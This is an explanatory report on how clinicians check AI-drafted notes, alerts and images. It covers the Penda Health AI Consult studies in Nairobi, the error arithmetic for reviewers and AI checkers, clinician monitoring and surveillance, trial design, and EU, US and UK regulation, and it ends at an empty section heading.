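Software can check a scribe's note by searching the recording for support for each statement. It then has to search the recording for symptoms, medicines and instructions that the note leaves out. This second search could be more useful, because omissions are hard to notice when rereading a note.

*Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* describes an "auditing model" for checking diagnoses. The software lists every diagnosis that is plausible given the evidence and flags the clinician's diagnosis only if it is not on the list. This should keep warnings rare, but the check misses wrong diagnoses that are plausible. If the list for a breathless patient includes both pneumonia and a blood clot in the lung, a doctor who wrongly chooses pneumonia gets no warning. The paper suggests that such a check may suit medical students and junior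 clinicians best, and could tell them when to ask a senior colleague.

Some people who work with medical AI wanted this kind of help before language models were common. *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems* (Macrae, 2024) draws on interviews with 35 regulators, developers, clinicians and others in England between 2019 and 2021. One healthcare manager wanted AI to be "just a hand to help spot the errors" in scans that doctors had read. A clinician said he would not want a tool that filled his list of urgent cases with junk. Interviewees also noted that the same software could double-check a radiologist or replace one, so a hospital that buys a checker for safety may later be tempted to use it to save money.

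### AI Consult at Penda Health

The largest body of evidence on an AI checker in routine care comes from Penda Health, a network of 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship, see most patients. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check clinicians' own decisions rather than another AI's drafts, so the evidence applies only indirectly to AI scribes.

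Whenever a clinician finishes typing in an important part of the record and moves on, the software sends the record to the model, which returns one of three signals:

- **Green:** a tick, meaning that the model found no concerns.
- **Yellow:** a bell that the clinician can open or ignore.
- **Red:** a pop-up that she has to acknowledge before she can continue, though she can still keep her decision.

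In one case, a clinician prescribed the antibiotic metronidazole for a toddler with diarrhoea. The clinician removed the drug after a red alert that there was no sign of an infection it would treat.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda arrived at this design. Clinicians had to request advice from an earlier version, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. Penda then tried checking the record when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan, and changing it was awkward. Penda added the green tick later because, without it, clinicians waited in case a warning was coming.

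From late January to mid-April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The study covered 57 clinicians with the tool, 49 without it and 39,579 visits. (The paper's headline figure of 39,849 seems to be a mistake, because the visits in the two groups add up to 39,579.) For clinicians without the tool, the software ran in "shadow mode", recording warnings but showing them to nobody.

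A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the records of 5,666 randomly selected visits. The table covers the main period, from March onwards. Its error rates are approximate because they are calculated from the relative reductions in the paper and the number of visits needed to prevent one error.

| Part of the visit | Errors without AI Consult | Errors with AI Consult | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) |
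|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% (22 to 41%) |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1 to 19%) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7 to 24%) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7 to 18%) |

The reduction in testing errors was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for differences between clinicians, clinics and patients. The raters saw only the written records, and clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes (a median of about 600 characters by the end, against 490), so part of the improvement may reflect fuller notes rather than better care. This is most likely for the patient history, where a missing sentence counts as an error. When two raters assessed the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was low, with a kappa between 0.22 and 0.29.

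Among patients whom Penda reached by phone eight days later, 3.8% of the AI Consult group and 4.3% of the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. Visits with AI Consult took longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0.

The signals distinguished better decisions from worse ones. The raters found a treatment error in 68% of visits when the last signal about treatment was red, and in 34% when it was green. A clinician who treats green as approval will therefore let many errors through.

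### What changed clinicians' response to the warnings

AI Consult had little effect at first because clinicians often left the problems it flagged uncorrected. Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red", meaning at least one part of the visit still had a red signal at the end. In the first weeks, this share was 35 to 40% both for clinicians who could see the warnings and for those who could not.

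Penda then tried to change this. Respected colleagues in each clinic explained the tool and coached the others. Managers told clinicians their left-in-red rates and how they ranked against their peers, and praised those who used the tool well. The share left in red fell to 20% among clinicians with AI Consult and stayed near 40% among the rest. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month, which could be due to chance, and 13% in the main period.

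Coaching may not explain all of the improvement. During the first month, Penda also fixed slow software and rewrote instructions that produced pointless warnings. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) cites warnings about missing blood pressure readings for children, which Penda does not routinely take. Clinicians would have had good reason to pay more attention to the remaining warnings once these stopped.

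Clinicians with AI Consult also seem to have learned from it. The share of visits in which their first decision triggered a red warning fell from 45% to 35%, and it did not fall among the other clinicians. But those who left the most visits in red got worse again towards the end, so Penda's feedback appears to have worked best on clinicians who were already receptive to it.

OpenAI funded the study, advised on the tool's development, chose the physicians who rated the records and helped to analyse the results. Several of its employees are co-authors of the paper. Random assignment and masked ratings offer some protection against bias, but OpenAI sells the model and had an obvious interest in the result.

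### The randomised trial that followed

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a more independent trial, funded by the Gates Foundation. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for the tool but had no role in the trial's design or analysis. Between April and July 2025, the researchers enrolled 9,691 patients at Penda's 16 clinics and randomised 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult.

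The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, an unplanned move to higher-level care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis. It occurred in 2.2% of patients whose clinician had AI Consult and 2.0% of the rest. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably changed the direction of the result because some clinics contributed very unequal numbers of patients to the two groups, including one that had 329 patients with AI Consult and 24 without.

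The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. The results make a benefit that large unlikely, but they cannot rule out a small one. Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her catch signs of a heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home, and a specialist confirmed the defect. A few cases like this matter greatly to the families but would barely change a 2% failure rate.

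As in the earlier study, the records improved. Physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating for the treatment plan were 1.71 times as high with AI Consult (95% confidence interval 1.25 to 2.34). However, clinicians could copy the AI's suggestions into the record. The trial found no significant difference in whether clinicians prescribed antibiotics and malaria drugs correctly, or in how often they started treatment for high blood pressure.

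The checker was usually right. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 918 mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the clinicians' response justified in only 284 cases, so it must have found fault with at least half of the partial responses. Unlike the earlier rollout, the trial added no incentives to use the tool.

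The control group may also have performed better than usual. The trial began in the same network four days after the rollout ended. Unless clinicians stayed in the same groups, some in the control group had just spent weeks using AI Consult and may have kept the habits they learned from it.

The model cost about four cents per patient, so the main burden of such a checker is the attention it requires from clinicians. The median visit in this trial took 11 minutes in both groups, which suggests that the longer visits in the earlier study are not inevitable.

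### Checkers for notes and radiology reports

Most studies of AI that checks finished documents for errors have taken place outside routine care. In *Potential of GPT-4 for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports*, Gertz, Dratsch and colleagues (2024) inserted 150 errors into 100 of 200 reports, including omissions and left-right confusions. GPT-4 found 83% of the errors, while senior radiologists averaged 89% and less experienced ones 80%. GPT-4 took a few seconds per report, and the fastest human reader took about 25 seconds.

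GPT-4 had the reports but not the scans. It could detect contradictions within a report, such as a fracture in the left wrist and a recommended cast for the right, but not a fracture the radiologist had missed. A checker that reads a scribe's note without the recording has the same limitation, because a note can give the wrong dose and still be internally consistent.

Clinical notes may be harder to check than radiology reports. In *MEDEC* (2024), Ben Abacha and colleagues tested language models on clinical texts, some of which contained an error in diagnosis, treatment or another part of care. Doctors did better than the models, though newer models may have closed the gap. None of this work shows how many more errors clinicians would correct if a checker warned them during routine work.

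### How many errors get past both the reviewer and the checker

In the clinic with 1,000 drafts a week, the reviewing doctors miss 35 of the 50 errors (70%). Suppose the clinic adds a checker that misses 40% of the 50, or 20. The number that get past both depends on whether the doctors and the checker miss the same errors:

**Errors passed = errors the reviewers miss × share of those errors that the checker also misses**

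If the checker's misses are independent of the doctors' misses, it misses 40% of the 35 errors that the doctors missed, so 14 errors go uncaught. If the checker misses only errors that the doctors also miss, all 20 of its misses go uncaught.

| Who catches the error | Independent misses | Checker misses only what reviewers also miss |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 9 | 15 |
| Only the reviewers | 6 | 0 |
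| Only the checker | 21 | 15 |
| Neither | 14 | 20 |

Either result is much better than the original 35. But in the right-hand column, the reviewers catch nothing that the checker misses, so the clinic would let through 20 errors whether or not anyone read the drafts. A manager who knew this might stop paying for review time, which would leave patients with no protection if an update made the checker worse.

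False alarms make the checker less attractive. If it wrongly flags 10% of the 950 sound drafts, it produces 95 false alerts along with 30 correct ones, so 76% of its alerts are false. At a minute each, they take the time of about six appointments. If the checker runs after the doctors have made their corrections, more than 80% of its alerts are false, because the doctors have already fixed some of the errors it would find. Only 21 useful alerts remain if the misses are independent, or 15 if they overlap.

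Doctors who get so many false alerts will start to dismiss alerts, as they do with drug warnings. If they acted on only three quarters of the useful alerts, about 19 errors would pass instead of 14, or 24 instead of 20. Cutting false alerts from 10% to 2% of sound drafts would leave only 19 a week. But a stricter threshold usually makes a checker miss more errors, so the clinic has to measure both false alerts and missed errors.

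### Why the checker should not use the same model as the drafter

A checker built on the model that wrote the draft is more likely to miss its errors than one built on a different model. If the model learned an outdated dose during training, it may write that dose in the note and then accept it as correct when asked to check. It is also less likely to flag wording that is typical of its own output. Having the same model check its work can still catch careless slips, but it is a poor way to find false information the model learned in training.

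Two different models can share errors as well. Many models are trained on much of the same text, so both may repeat a common misconception. They may also work from the same faulty input. If the scribe's speech recognition transcribed a dose incorrectly, any checker that reads only the transcript will accept the wrong dose. A checker that transcribes the recording again with different software might find the mistake.

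A clinic can use planted errors to test whether the checker misses the same errors as the doctors. If the doctors miss 70 of 100 planted errors and the checker misses 40, the clinic can count how many errors both missed. About 28 (40% of 70) would suggest that the checker's misses are independent of the doctors', while 40 would mean that the doctors also missed every error the checker missed. This does not test whether the checker shares the drafter's errors, because the drafter did not make the planted ones. To test that, the clinic needs real errors that experts found in past drafts.

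The clinic can begin by running the checker on records of past visits. Running it in shadow mode, on current patients but with its output hidden from clinicians, gives more realistic results but can produce warnings that nobody reads. During the Penda rollout, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after seeing a clinician who did not have access to AI Consult. The software had produced several red alerts, hidden from the clinician, that recommended a closer examination of the heart and lungs. A clinic that uses shadow mode should have someone read the most urgent alerts as they arrive.

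### What monitoring can reveal about attention and fatigue

Computer logs can show that a doctor signed a note too quickly to have read it, but a note staying open doesn't prove that she read it. Penda's use of left-in-red rates is the closest example here of logs improving how clinicians respond to AI. Those rates measured what clinicians did after a warning, not how carefully they read, and Penda combined them with coaching and software repairs.

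Eye tracking can show that a doctor never looked at the dose, but people can also look straight at an error without noticing it. The intensive care simulation and the pharmacy trial used eye tracking only to understand what people did, not to warn them. A screen that highlighted the unread parts of a note before the doctor signs it would be worth testing, but doctors might just learn to run their eyes down the page without reading.

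Doctors' notes may show signs of fatigue. Hsu, Obermeyer and Tan (2025), in *A machine learning model using clinical notes to identify physician fatigue*, studied notes from 129,228 emergency department visits and trained a model to recognise those written by physicians who had worked at least five of the previous seven days. The model also gave higher scores to notes from night shifts and busy periods, when physicians are likely to be tired. For each standard deviation increase in the score, tests for heart attack were 19% less likely to find one, which suggests that the physicians were worse at choosing which patients to test.

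The researchers used the physicians' working days as a proxy for fatigue, which they did not measure directly. A hospital can tell from the rota who has worked five days out of seven. The model would be useful only if it identified tired doctors who could not be identified from the rota, and if someone could relieve them. The study used past records and did not test whether acting on the score improved care.

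The model may also misjudge fatigue in clinics that use ambient scribes. The clearest sign of fatigue was predictable wording, which is typical of language models too. Notes written by language models scored 74% higher for fatigue than those written by physicians. A scribe's wording might therefore lead the model to rate a well-rested doctor as exhausted.

Wearable devices avoid this problem. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Applying a Smartwatch to Predict Work-related Fatigue for Emergency Healthcare Professionals*, gave smartwatches to doctors and nurses in the emergency department of a Taiwanese teaching hospital and built models to predict work-related fatigue. The study did not aim to improve the review of AI output. A watch can also reveal health information that a doctor's employer should not have, such as an irregular heartbeat.

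### The argument over surveillance

Cohen, Ajunwa and Parikh (2025) warn in *Medical AI and Clinician Surveillance* that hospitals could use tools meant to help patients and clinicians to watch staff instead. Their first example is the ambient scribe, which records and interprets what a doctor says in every visit. An employer that bought one to write notes could later use it to score the doctor's manner or count her minutes of small talk. The Berkman Klein Center's summary of the article (2025) quotes a similar concern that software for patient messages "could be used to monitor clinicians' responsiveness, tone, and diagnostic reasoning" and lead to micromanagement.

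Part of the danger is that the tool's purpose changes after staff have agreed to it. A doctor who accepted a scribe to save typing did not agree to have her bedside manner assessed, and she may find it hard to refuse once every note depends on the software. Monitoring could also make care worse. A doctor who knows that software scores her conversations may avoid discussing a colleague's mistake frankly, or keep a draft open for an extra minute while she does something else. Patients are recorded too, and some may say less if they know managers could listen.

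One reason to monitor clinicians is that patients cannot see whether anyone read their notes. An infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died during the first month of the Penda rollout. AI Consult had issued several red alerts recommending oxygen and another look at the child's breathing. Penda could not establish whether the clinician had seen them, because the software did not always display red alerts reliably then and Penda was not yet recording acknowledgements. With a log, Penda would have known whether to fix the display or talk to the clinician, and might have been able to clear the clinician of blame.

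Pilots accept a good deal of monitoring for similar reasons. Many airlines analyse data from routine flights to find dangerous habits before they cause an accident, under agreements that limit when the data can be used to punish crews. The comparison is imperfect because a flight recorder mostly measures the aircraft, while a scribe records private conversations. But it shows that staff can accept detailed monitoring when they trust the rules on how it is used.

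Both sides have a point, and which argument is stronger depends on what data the hospital collects. Records of doctors acknowledging red alerts reveal little about their private lives and can explain a patient's death. Tracking eye movements and heart rates is much more intrusive, and there is little evidence that it would make review safer. A hospital could reasonably start by recording only the acknowledgements.

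### Terms that both sides might accept

Before the hospital switches on any monitoring, an agreement should settle who sees the data, for what purpose and for how long. The terms below are a starting point for negotiation, and the time limits are examples.

| Question | What clinicians might accept | What a patient-safety team might accept |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees the data? | Each doctor sees her own, and managers see only totals for groups | The same, but a named safety lead who does not manage her can open her data after a serious error |
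| For what purpose? | Repairing software, planning staffing and offering training, but never pay or discipline | The same, with written exceptions for falsified records and immediate danger to patients |
| For how long? | 30 days for anything that identifies a doctor | 90 days, because some errors take weeks to come to light, and several years for group totals |

The exceptions are likely to be the hardest part. If "danger to patients" covers any missed error, the protection is worthless, because every doctor misses some. The agreement could limit the exception to conduct that would lead to an investigation however the hospital found out about it, such as signing notes for visits that never took place. Clinicians' representatives should also have to approve any new use of the data, and the vendor's contract should impose the same limits.

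If a patient sues, a court may require the hospital to keep data it had promised to delete, and the hospital should tell clinicians this at the outset. Experts also need recordings to check notes for omissions, so the hospital could keep a small random sample until they have finished and delete the other recordings on the normal schedule.

Penda's feedback would need only small changes to fit these terms. A doctor could see privately how often she left red alerts unresolved and how this compared with her colleagues, then choose whether to discuss it with a coach. Penda's managers knew who was ignoring alerts and approached them directly, so making the feedback private might reduce its benefit. However, the clinicians who ignored the most alerts did not show lasting improvement even then.

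Fatigue scores need stricter rules than alert logs because they concern a doctor's health. The doctor should see her score first, and a high one should entitle her to take a break or hand over her remaining drafts. If the hospital has nobody to take over the drafts, it should not collect the score, because doing so would only create evidence that she was too tired to work safely and that her employer knew.

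## Choosing, trialling and governing the measures

Every measure described so far assumes that a clinician should check the AI's output. Some critics think hospitals and regulators should rely on clinicians much less, and a hospital should consider their arguments before spending money on better review.

### The case against relying on clinician review

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, 2026) describes an endocrinologist who scans a patient's thyroid and judges a lump to be a harmless cyst. An AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the AI's output, the patient may have treatment he doesn't need. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons and reassure him, and she may be liable for a delayed diagnosis if the AI was right. The paper argues that this arrangement shifts responsibility for the AI's safety from its developers to doctors, who are already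 short of time and can't see how the tool reached its answer.

Some faults are also impossible to see in a single case. Price (2026) argues in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* that clinicians are poorly prepared for their part in governance. One of his examples, described in The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*, is an algorithm that detected pneumonia well at the hospital where it was developed but failed at others. It had learned features of the first hospital's surroundings instead of signs of disease. A radiologist reading one X-ray at a time would struggle to discover this. The paperwork would be little help, because fewer than 5% of the AI systems that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 2012 and 2020 disclosed the racial make-up of their data.

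Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026), in the *Lancet* viewpoint *Who's really in the loop?*, call clinician review symbolic reassurance. They point out that a single reviewer can easily miss harm to a particular group. For example, if an AI misses more skin cancers in older women with dark skin, a doctor who sees two such patients a year will not notice the pattern. They add that clinicians in many poorer countries have so many patients that continuous review is unrealistic and may increase risk.

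These critics claim that doctors miss errors, and also that a hospital has less reason to insist on a better AI if it believes a doctor will catch whatever the AI gets wrong. Patients could then be worse off than if everyone had admitted that nobody was really checking.

Others would remove the clinician from some decisions. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports an argument by the investor Vinod Khosla, the oncologist Ezekiel Emanuel and others that AI alone could outperform doctors who use AI, so keeping a human involved may make care worse. Some of the people making this argument have a financial interest in AI. Physicians also have an interest in the answer, and 99% of those surveyed by Sermo said that physicians should keep the final authority.

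The evidence for AI working alone comes mostly from reasoning tasks. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) accepts that on such tasks AI alone can outperform clinicians with access to the same AI, but notes that the tasks do not reflect the breadth or depth of clinical practice. In a written case, somebody has already examined the patient and decided which facts to include. In a clinic, the doctor can see which knee a patient is pointing at when they say "it hurts here", but an AI scribe has only the audio.

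Even poor review stops some errors. In the clinic with 1,000 drafts a week, doctors who catch only 30% of errors still stop 15 a week. However, review can also block good advice. In the intensive care simulation, physicians stopped 83% of unsafe recommendations and 29% of safe ones. If they behaved the same way with an AI whose recommendations were unsafe 5% of the time, then out of 1,000 recommendations:

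Unsafe recommendations stopped = 50 × 0.83 = 41.5

Safe recommendations stopped = 950 × 0.29 = 275.5

The physicians would stop nearly seven safe recommendations for each unsafe one. Review would do more good than harm only if an unsafe dose did about seven times as much damage as losing a safe recommendation. That may well be true of the extreme doses in the simulation, but it is less likely to be true of a suggestion to repeat a blood test. Physicians would also probably grow less suspicious of an AI that was usually right.

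Price proposes giving clinicians clear, limited roles for now and eventually testing AI as a tool that must work with little clinical oversight, with experts auditing random samples. This division of labour is sensible because clinicians can catch errors that conflict with what they know about the patient in front of them, while faults that appear only across hundreds of patients need central testing and local audits. But Price notes that many small hospitals can't afford local testing and leave the job to their clinicians, so the hospitals with the least capacity for review may rely most on clinicians to do it.

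### Four conditions for useful review

Van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen offer a middle position in an *npj Digital Medicine* commentary. According to Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, they argue that human judgement protects patients only when the reviewer has:

- knowledge of the system
- time to assess its output
- authority to challenge its recommendations
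- the practical ability to intervene.

Clinicians may have permission to override the software but no practical way to do it. For example, a nurse may be allowed to reject a risk score but be unable to stop the treatment the software has already ordered because she can't find the button that cancels it.

*Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* (Atiku, Olakotan and colleagues, 2026) applies similar conditions to one reviewer and one task at a time. They ask what the reviewer is responsible for, how hard the checking is, and whether she has the information, time and authority to do it. Their test case is the discharge of a newborn baby. Whether a baby is ready to go home depends on the record, on what several nurses saw at the bedside and on how confident the parents are. If AI drafted the discharge summary, one nurse might have to sign it without access to most of that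 knowledge. She could be unable to check the summary even if she is excellent at reviewing medicines lists.

The example is hypothetical. Atiku and colleagues analysed 64 Reddit threads, only a few of which discussed AI documentation in any depth, and observed no AI-assisted discharges. Their test is useful mainly because a hospital has to name the reviewer to apply it. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* similarly recommends specifying who reviews, when, with what information, with what authority to override, and how they document the review. A hospital that can't specify all five should not count the review as a safeguard.

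Meeting the four conditions does not guarantee that reviewers catch errors. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had training, time and complete freedom to ignore the AI, yet flawed advice still lowered their scores. A hospital that meets the conditions therefore still has to measure how many errors its reviewers catch.

### Matching measures to the task

The right safeguards depend partly on the task. If the reviewer can't see the evidence, neither prompts nor extra time will help her. If she has only seconds to decide, the hospital needs another safeguard. If she has both evidence and time, the frequency and severity of errors determine how much review is justified.

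| | Scribe note | Patient message | Diagnostic image |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often errors occur | About 5% of rated drafts had a serious error in the UC Davis pilot | Needs local measurement, because experiments choose their own error rate | Varies by tool and hospital |
| A severe error | A wrong dose that later notes repeat | Routine advice for an emergency | A missed cancer or an unnecessary biopsy |
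| Evidence the reviewer can see | Her memory, and the recording if the hospital keeps it | The patient's message and chart | The scan and earlier scans |
| Time to decide | Usually until the end of the day | Minutes if urgent, otherwise a day or so | Minutes for a stroke, days for screening |

For a scribe note, the first measure should be protected review time soon after the visit, while the doctor still remembers what the patient said. Links to the recording are suited to checking doses, and an AI tool that checks the note against the recording is suited to finding omissions. Highlighting doubtful phrases is a poor fit unless another measure covers omissions. Asking doctors to judge first works only in a shortened form, such as listing the plan before reading the draft. The hospital should try planted errors on messages before using them in notes.

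When a doctor reviews an AI-drafted reply to a patient's message, she has the patient's words in front of her, and the main danger is that a fluent draft distracts her from them. The best measures to try are asking her how urgent the message is before she sees the draft, and planting errors in draft replies to invented patients. Source links add little when the source is a paragraph long. Delaying every draft by 30 seconds would waste time, since most messages are routine.

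**For diagnostic images**, confidence cues are more promising than for text, because image classifiers produce confidence values that a hospital can check against biopsies or later scans. Radiologists can record their own finding before seeing the AI's, which takes little extra time but may slightly lower accuracy when the AI is nearly always right. The hospital can also slip old scans with known diagnoses into the reading list, as the mammography researchers did. Word counts and edit distances are irrelevant, and an AI checker that reads only the report can't find a tumour the radiologist missed.

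Some imaging tools already limit review to certain cases. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* describes a system for prostate MRI that sends uncertain scans to manual review. Users must also be able to override the system and send a case to a radiologist, for example when the image is poor. Referring only uncertain scans saves time but offers no protection when the AI is confident and wrong, so someone should also read a random sample of the scans the system did not refer.

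If nobody can review the AI's output in time, the hospital may have to let the AI act and have staff check afterwards. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* calls this "human-on-the-loop" oversight. It is reasonable for sorting routine messages into folders, because staff can move a message back, but much harder to justify for starting a drug.

### Designing a trial

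Suppose a health system with 40 clinics wants to know whether a question about urgency helps doctors catch errors in AI-drafted messages. It should first run the AI in shadow mode for a few weeks while experts count the errors to measure the error rate. Then it should turn on the drafts and plant errors in replies to invented patients to measure the baseline detection rate.

*From model failure to system harm* recommends testing how people respond when the software gives incorrect advice and when it deliberately withholds a recommendation. The second test shows whether doctors have begun to treat the software's silence as reassurance. Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025), in *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, likewise propose measuring how AI assistance affects people's performance, instead of testing the AI alone, before it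 is deployed.

The health system should then add one measure at a time. If it introduced protected time and the question together and detection rose, it might keep giving up appointments for a benefit that came entirely from the question. Once a trial shows that a measure works, every clinic can keep it while the next trial tests another.

#### Randomising by clinic or by week

Randomising individual doctors is simple, but doctors in the same clinic talk to each other and often share an inbox. Randomising whole clinics avoids this at the price of a larger trial, because doctors in one clinic tend to have similar habits:

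**Planted errors needed = number needed if all are independent × [1 + (errors per clinic − 1) × intraclass correlation]**

The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between clinics. To detect a rise from 30% to 45%, the trial needs about 160 independent planted errors in each group. If each clinic gets 20 and the intraclass correlation is 0.05 (an assumption to check in the baseline period), the trial needs 160 × 1.95 = 312 errors and 16 clinics per group. Doubling the errors to 40 per clinic only reduces this to 12 clinics per group, so it is usually better to recruit more clinics than to plant more errors in each.

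A small hospital can instead randomise by week, switching a measure on and off in an unpredictable order. Each clinic then acts as its own comparison, so the trial needs fewer clinics. This works for a confidence cue, which disappears when switched off. It works less well for the urgency question, because doctors may keep asking themselves it in the weeks without the prompt, and the trial would then underestimate the benefit. Using four-week blocks and leaving the first week of each out of the analysis would reduce this problem but not remove it.

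#### What to measure

The main outcome should be clinically significant errors passed per 1,000 outputs. Planted errors show the detection rate, and a smaller expert review of real drafts shows whether the planted ones were realistic. The trial should also record:

- **Sound advice wrongly rejected.** Invented messages with sound drafts can measure this.
- **Time.** This includes reading, answering prompts, dealing with false alarms and working after hours.
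- **Staff experience.** A measure that doctors hate may not survive the trial, even if it works.

For imaging, the hospital should also count extra scans, biopsies and referrals. *From model failure to system harm* gives the example of a threshold that finds more disease but produces so many referrals that every patient waits longer. The hospital should record patient harm in the incident log, but harm will rarely be usable as the main outcome, since even the Nairobi trial was too small to show whether patients benefited.

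#### When to stop

The health system should write its stopping rules before the trial starts and let someone who did not choose the measure decide when to stop. It should suspend the AI if experts find a new kind of dangerous error. It can also set a limit on wrong rejections, such as ten for each extra error caught. It should decide in advance whether to respond by going back to the previous version, restricting the AI to simpler cases, or working without it.

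Managers also need a rule for when to stop a trial that shows good results. If they test the results every week for ten weeks and stop as soon as they are statistically significant at the 5% level, a useless measure has almost a one in five chance of appearing to work. They should decide beforehand how many planted errors the trial needs and test the results only when it reaches that number, unless a statistician has planned earlier tests.

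#### Why satisfaction and change rates are not enough

Satisfaction surveys and change rates cost much less than planting errors, so managers will be tempted to use them instead. The table shows how these two measures could mislead the clinic that has 1,000 drafts and 50 errors a week. All the figures are invented.

| | Baseline | Shorter drafts | Urgency question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors satisfied | 80% | 90% | 60% |
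| Drafts changed | 87% | 60% | 87% |
| Errors caught | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Errors passed | 35 | 40 | 25 |

Doctors like the shorter drafts and edit fewer of them, but they also read less carefully and miss five more errors a week. The question annoys them but leads them to make ten more corrections. The change rate stays the same because those corrections are in drafts they would have edited anyway. A manager who saw only the first two rows would mistake the fewer edits for progress and choose the shorter drafts.

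Satisfaction reflects whether the work feels easier, but it can't reflect errors a doctor never noticed. Most physicians in the message experiment found the drafts trustworthy despite the errors they had missed.

### What the law requires

The European Union has the most detailed rules. Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Article 26 sets out the duties of deployers, which here means hospitals and clinics. Together, the two articles cover three of the four conditions fairly directly.

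| Condition | What the AI Act requires |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | Reviewers can understand the system's capacities and limits and interpret its output, and have the necessary training |
| Time | Nothing explicit, although deployers must give reviewers "the necessary support" |
| Authority | Reviewers have the necessary authority and can decide to disregard or override the output |
| Ability to intervene | Reviewers can interrupt the system, for example with a stop button |

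The missing condition is time, which hospitals find the most expensive to provide. A regulator could reasonably read "support" as including time, but a hospital could argue that a training course and a telephone helpline are enough.

Article 14 also requires developers to enable reviewers to "remain aware" of automation bias. This is a low standard, since an on-screen warning might meet it without helping anyone catch an error. Laux and Ruschemeier argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the focus on developers neglects design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a developer can't control how many patients a hospital books each morning.

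*The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, recommends "explainability dashboards" and structured procedures for overriding the AI. In the experiments, clinicians often failed to use explanations to spot bad advice, so there is little reason to expect much from the dashboards. A record of measured detection rates would be much better evidence that oversight works, though neither article calls for one.

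Under Article 26, a hospital must also follow the developer's instructions and monitor how the system performs. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must tell the developer and the authorities and suspend use. It must tell staff and their representatives before using such a system at work, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. A hospital that has promised its doctors to delete identifying data after 30 days must therefore exempt these logs.

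#### Which systems, and from when

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will now apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028, and to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include employment, from 2 December 2027.

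Many ambient scribes will never come under these rules. Atiku and colleagues explain that software is high-risk if it counts as a medical device that needs an independent assessment, not merely because it writes clinical text. AI that helps diagnose disease from scans is much more likely to meet that test.

Older systems may also be exempt. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a high-risk system already in use before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, with a separate rule for systems intended for public authorities. In 2030, a hospital could be using a diagnostic tool that Article 14 does not cover, though the hospital can still write the same requirements into the contract.

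The exact duties may also change. Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that the European Commission must decide by 2 August 2027 which parts of the AI Act need not apply because existing device law already gives equal or better protection. Human oversight is unlikely to be among them because, according to the prostate MRI study, device law does not specifically require it. Official technical standards are also late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard, on quality management.

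The EU AI Act's Annex III covers AI that evaluates employees' performance, so software that scores doctors on how carefully they review AI output could count as high-risk from December 2027. Legal 500 also notes that emotion recognition at work has been unlawful since February 2025, with limited exceptions. An AI scribe that rates a doctor's warmth from her voice could already break that rule.

#### The United States and the United Kingdom

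US federal law has no general equivalent of Article 14. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that makes recommendations to clinicians from FDA regulation as a medical device, provided the clinicians can independently review the basis for each recommendation. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify. The Regulatory Review quotes FDA guidance that clinicians should be able to "apply their own judgment when making final decisions". The exemption depends on whether clinicians can review the basis, which is much easier to show than whether they do.

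California takes a similar approach to messages. Since January 2025, clinics there have had to tell patients when generative AI wrote a message about their health, unless a licensed provider read and reviewed it. A doctor who skims a draft and sends it may therefore remove the one sign that would have prompted the patient to check it.

The UK has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act. Its medicines regulator, the MHRA, regulates AI that counts as a medical device, and NHS safety standards require both the supplier of health software and the organisation introducing it to assess its hazards. A UK hospital could treat missed AI errors as one of those hazards and record the proportion of errors that reviewers catch as evidence of how well review controls the hazard. The General Medical Council holds doctors responsible for the decisions they make with AI.

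### Who is liable when a reviewer misses an error

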